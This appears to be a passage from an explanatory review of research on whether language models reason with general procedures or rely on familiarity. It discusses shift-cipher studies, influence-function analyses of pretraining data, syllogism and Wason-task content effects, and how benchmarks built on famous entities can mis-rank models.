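OpenAI's o1 was an early test of this prediction because it was trained to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version on some of the same tasks. The model did almost as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

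The difference returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list much more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. On shift ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a probable sentence, but worse with 12 when the answer was improbable. The probability of the answer still had a large effect, and accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. In all four tasks that varied this probability, the model also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. The length of the reasoning can therefore reveal a difference in difficulty even when accuracy is near 100%.

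*Strategy-Induct* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence. It gives models an explicit strategy for a task, and on shift ciphers this helped most with the less common shifts. It also improved the results of some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting. If spelling out the procedure helps most where examples are scarce, part of the difficulty must be in finding or following it.

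*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o was asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The model described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It evidently could apply the rule to meaningless letters, since it decoded the second word correctly, but it replaced the first with a similar English word. Names may be vulnerable to the same kind of error because the surrounding text seldom determines what a name should be. *CipherBank* (2025) reports many errors in decoding names in two other ciphers, including some by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

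Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured the starting preferences more directly. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift fits random letters better than another, yet each model clearly preferred some, and the preferences differed between models. The experiment doesn't distinguish a preference for a particular cipher from a preference for a particular number.

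None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, where such models were almost perfect on easy mathematical and algorithmic variants at high reasoning effort, and one of them became much less consistent at low effort. One would expect this from the argument about reliability.

### Learning procedures from many documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the best case that models learn general procedures. They asked which training documents made a model's answers more probable. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with influence functions:

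influence ≈ −(∇ log P(answer))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document).

Each ∇ lists how much a small change in each parameter would alter either the log-probability of the answer or L, the model's prediction error on the document. The matrix H describes how sharply the overall training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. In directions where the error rises slowly, one document can shift the parameters further. A document has a large positive influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

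Documents can influence longer and more surprising answers more, so Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content, −log P(answer). If a document raises an answer's log-probability by 0.1 and the answer's information content is 10, the score is 0.01.

They applied this to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and solved 40 mathematical ones in written steps. The researchers ranked five million pieces of training text by their influence on each answer.

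The 500 most influential pieces of text contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The influential text for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, it included textbook problems that use the slope formula and a JavaScript function that computes slopes. Such text appeared among the top 100 pieces for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger.

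Text that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. The overlap was also absent for most control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so similar phrasing is unlikely to explain it.

These results fit the contrast drawn earlier between rules, which appear in many documents, and rare facts, which appear in few. But they cover a favourable case, because the researchers chose kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, and the questions varied the numbers, not the names. Influence mostly did not carry over from one kind of mathematics to another, so the study supports the view that models can apply a known rule to new numbers, but it provides little evidence about new rules.

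The sample was also only a small part of the training text, so rare documents outside the sample that contain the exact answers might have had more influence than anything in it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained solutions to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and these were not among the most influential pieces of text. Their estimates of influence leave out the attention layers and all training after pretraining.

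Other studies change the training or the prompt instead of estimating influence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models first trained on abstract data later did better on two tests of common-sense reasoning. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that particular kinds of such data improve particular skills, which suggests that some of the transfer is narrow. Both papers use "procedural" for data generated by an algorithm, whereas Ruis and colleagues use it for text that shows how to do something. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) uses the word in a sense closer to theirs, and finds that retrieving methods from earlier solutions while a model is answering improves open reasoning models in mathematics, science and programming.

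Ruis and colleagues explicitly don't claim that training frequency has no effect on reasoning in language models. Their findings are compatible with those of McCoy and colleagues. Many documents show how to calculate a slope and few show a cipher that shifts letters by 2, so a model may have a general procedure for the first and not for the second.

### Procedures mixed with shortcuts

A third position is that the same model contains both general procedures and shortcuts that interfere with them. Some of the evidence comes from syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers." In 2025, Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced how models handle them. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), they found that the model suppresses the term the premises share (here, "birds") and carries the remaining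 information forward to the conclusion, while other attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) bring in beliefs about the subject that contaminate the result. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also interprets the work as showing reasoning mechanisms that are independent of content but entangled with world knowledge.

A model can memorise answers without losing a general procedure for finding them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on addition and two-hop questions, some of which were labelled with wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers but kept the mechanisms for finding the right ones, and relied on those mechanisms to produce the memorised answers. So a wrong answer on one question doesn't prove that a model lacks the procedure.

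The mixed view fits much of the evidence from entity comparisons, where larger models tended to follow their own figures when these were reliable and surface cues when they were not. But it can fit almost any result unless researchers specify in advance when the shortcut should determine the answer. The odds calculation implies one such condition, which is that the procedure's output is too unreliable to outweigh the shortcut.

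### How people compare

People also reason better about some subjects than others, so sensitivity to content doesn't by itself show that a model isn't reasoning. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, logical problems with the same structure but different content.

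Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on several reasoning tasks, including the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such problems right. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16. The models were also generally more accurate with realistic rules. Both people and models tended to accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion was believable. The researchers suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models.

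McCoy and colleagues warn that tests designed for people tend to reveal the mistakes people make and may miss those peculiar to models. For example, a person who can decode shift ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 could almost certainly decode one with a shift of 2, so a test designed for people might not check it.

Believability also differs from rarity. "Seas are smaller than puddles" is unbelievable even though its words are common, while "Liau Hiok-hian left the council in 2022" is believable despite containing a rare name. Human content effects therefore don't explain why a model would reason worse about Liau when it has the dates.

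Invented words help separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of beliefs, because they are unfamiliar but carry no beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues found that using invented words made little difference in simple inferences about size. In the Wason task, PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well with invented words as with realistic rules, though the invented-word version also changed the inference somewhat. But with syllogisms, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call every argument containing invented words valid.

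Newer models handle invented words more consistently. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms and on variants that used nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions 99.2% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 81% of the time.

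The study also measured belief bias, the drop in accuracy when logic and believability conflict. The drop was 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. The second figure is misleading, because the study counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the conflicting cases are valid arguments, and Llama classified more than half of all valid arguments as invalid. A model with Llama's error rates on valid and invalid arguments would show a "bias" of about 23 points even if content had no effect on its answers.

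### Crossing facts with names

The explanations for an accuracy gap predict different results when researchers separately vary whether the model has the relevant facts and whether the names were common in its training data. The model has a fact if the fact is in the prompt or the model can recall it when asked. It may lack a date it needs for a politician whose name was common in training, or have every date for a councillor whose name was rare.

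| Explanation | Known facts, familiar names | Known facts, unfamiliar names | Unknown facts, familiar names | Unknown facts, unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | High | High | Near guessing | Near guessing |
| Procedure works less well on unfamiliar names | High | Lower | Near guessing | Near guessing |
| Preference for the more famous option | High, but lower when the less famous option is right | High, if both names are equally obscure | Good when the famous option is right, poor when it is wrong | Near guessing |
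| Preference for probable text | High | Lower if the answer is a rare name, less so as computation improves | Right mainly when a common answer is right | Right mainly when a common answer is right |
| Stored answers to whole questions | High | Lower without written steps, high with them | Sometimes high | Near guessing |

A benchmark that swaps famous entities for obscure ones mostly compares the first column of predictions with the last. Every explanation implies a drop between those two columns, so researchers need the two middle columns to tell the explanations apart.

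Such a test would need about 680 independent questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy, though matched pairs could reduce the number. Researchers should also count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Benchmarks built on famous entities

A benchmark made mostly of famous entities can rank models in the wrong order for someone who needs answers about obscure ones. Suppose model A gets 95% of familiar questions right and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while model B gets 90% and 85%. On a benchmark with nine familiar questions for every unfamiliar one, A scores 91.5% and B scores 89.5%. For a user who asks about both kinds equally often, B gets 87.5% right and A gets 77.5%.

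A high score on questions about famous entities is compatible with a general rule, many memorised answers or a mixture of both, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't show which. McCoy and colleagues make the same point about ciphers. A test made from ordinary sentences would rarely include improbable ones, so a model could seem to have mastered the cipher when it hadn't.

Developers could report accuracy separately for several levels of familiarity, and include questions that supply the facts. The questions also have to be hard enough for differences to show. On the easier sorting task, o1 seemed to perform about as well whether the order was common or rare, and a difference appeared only with harder lists.
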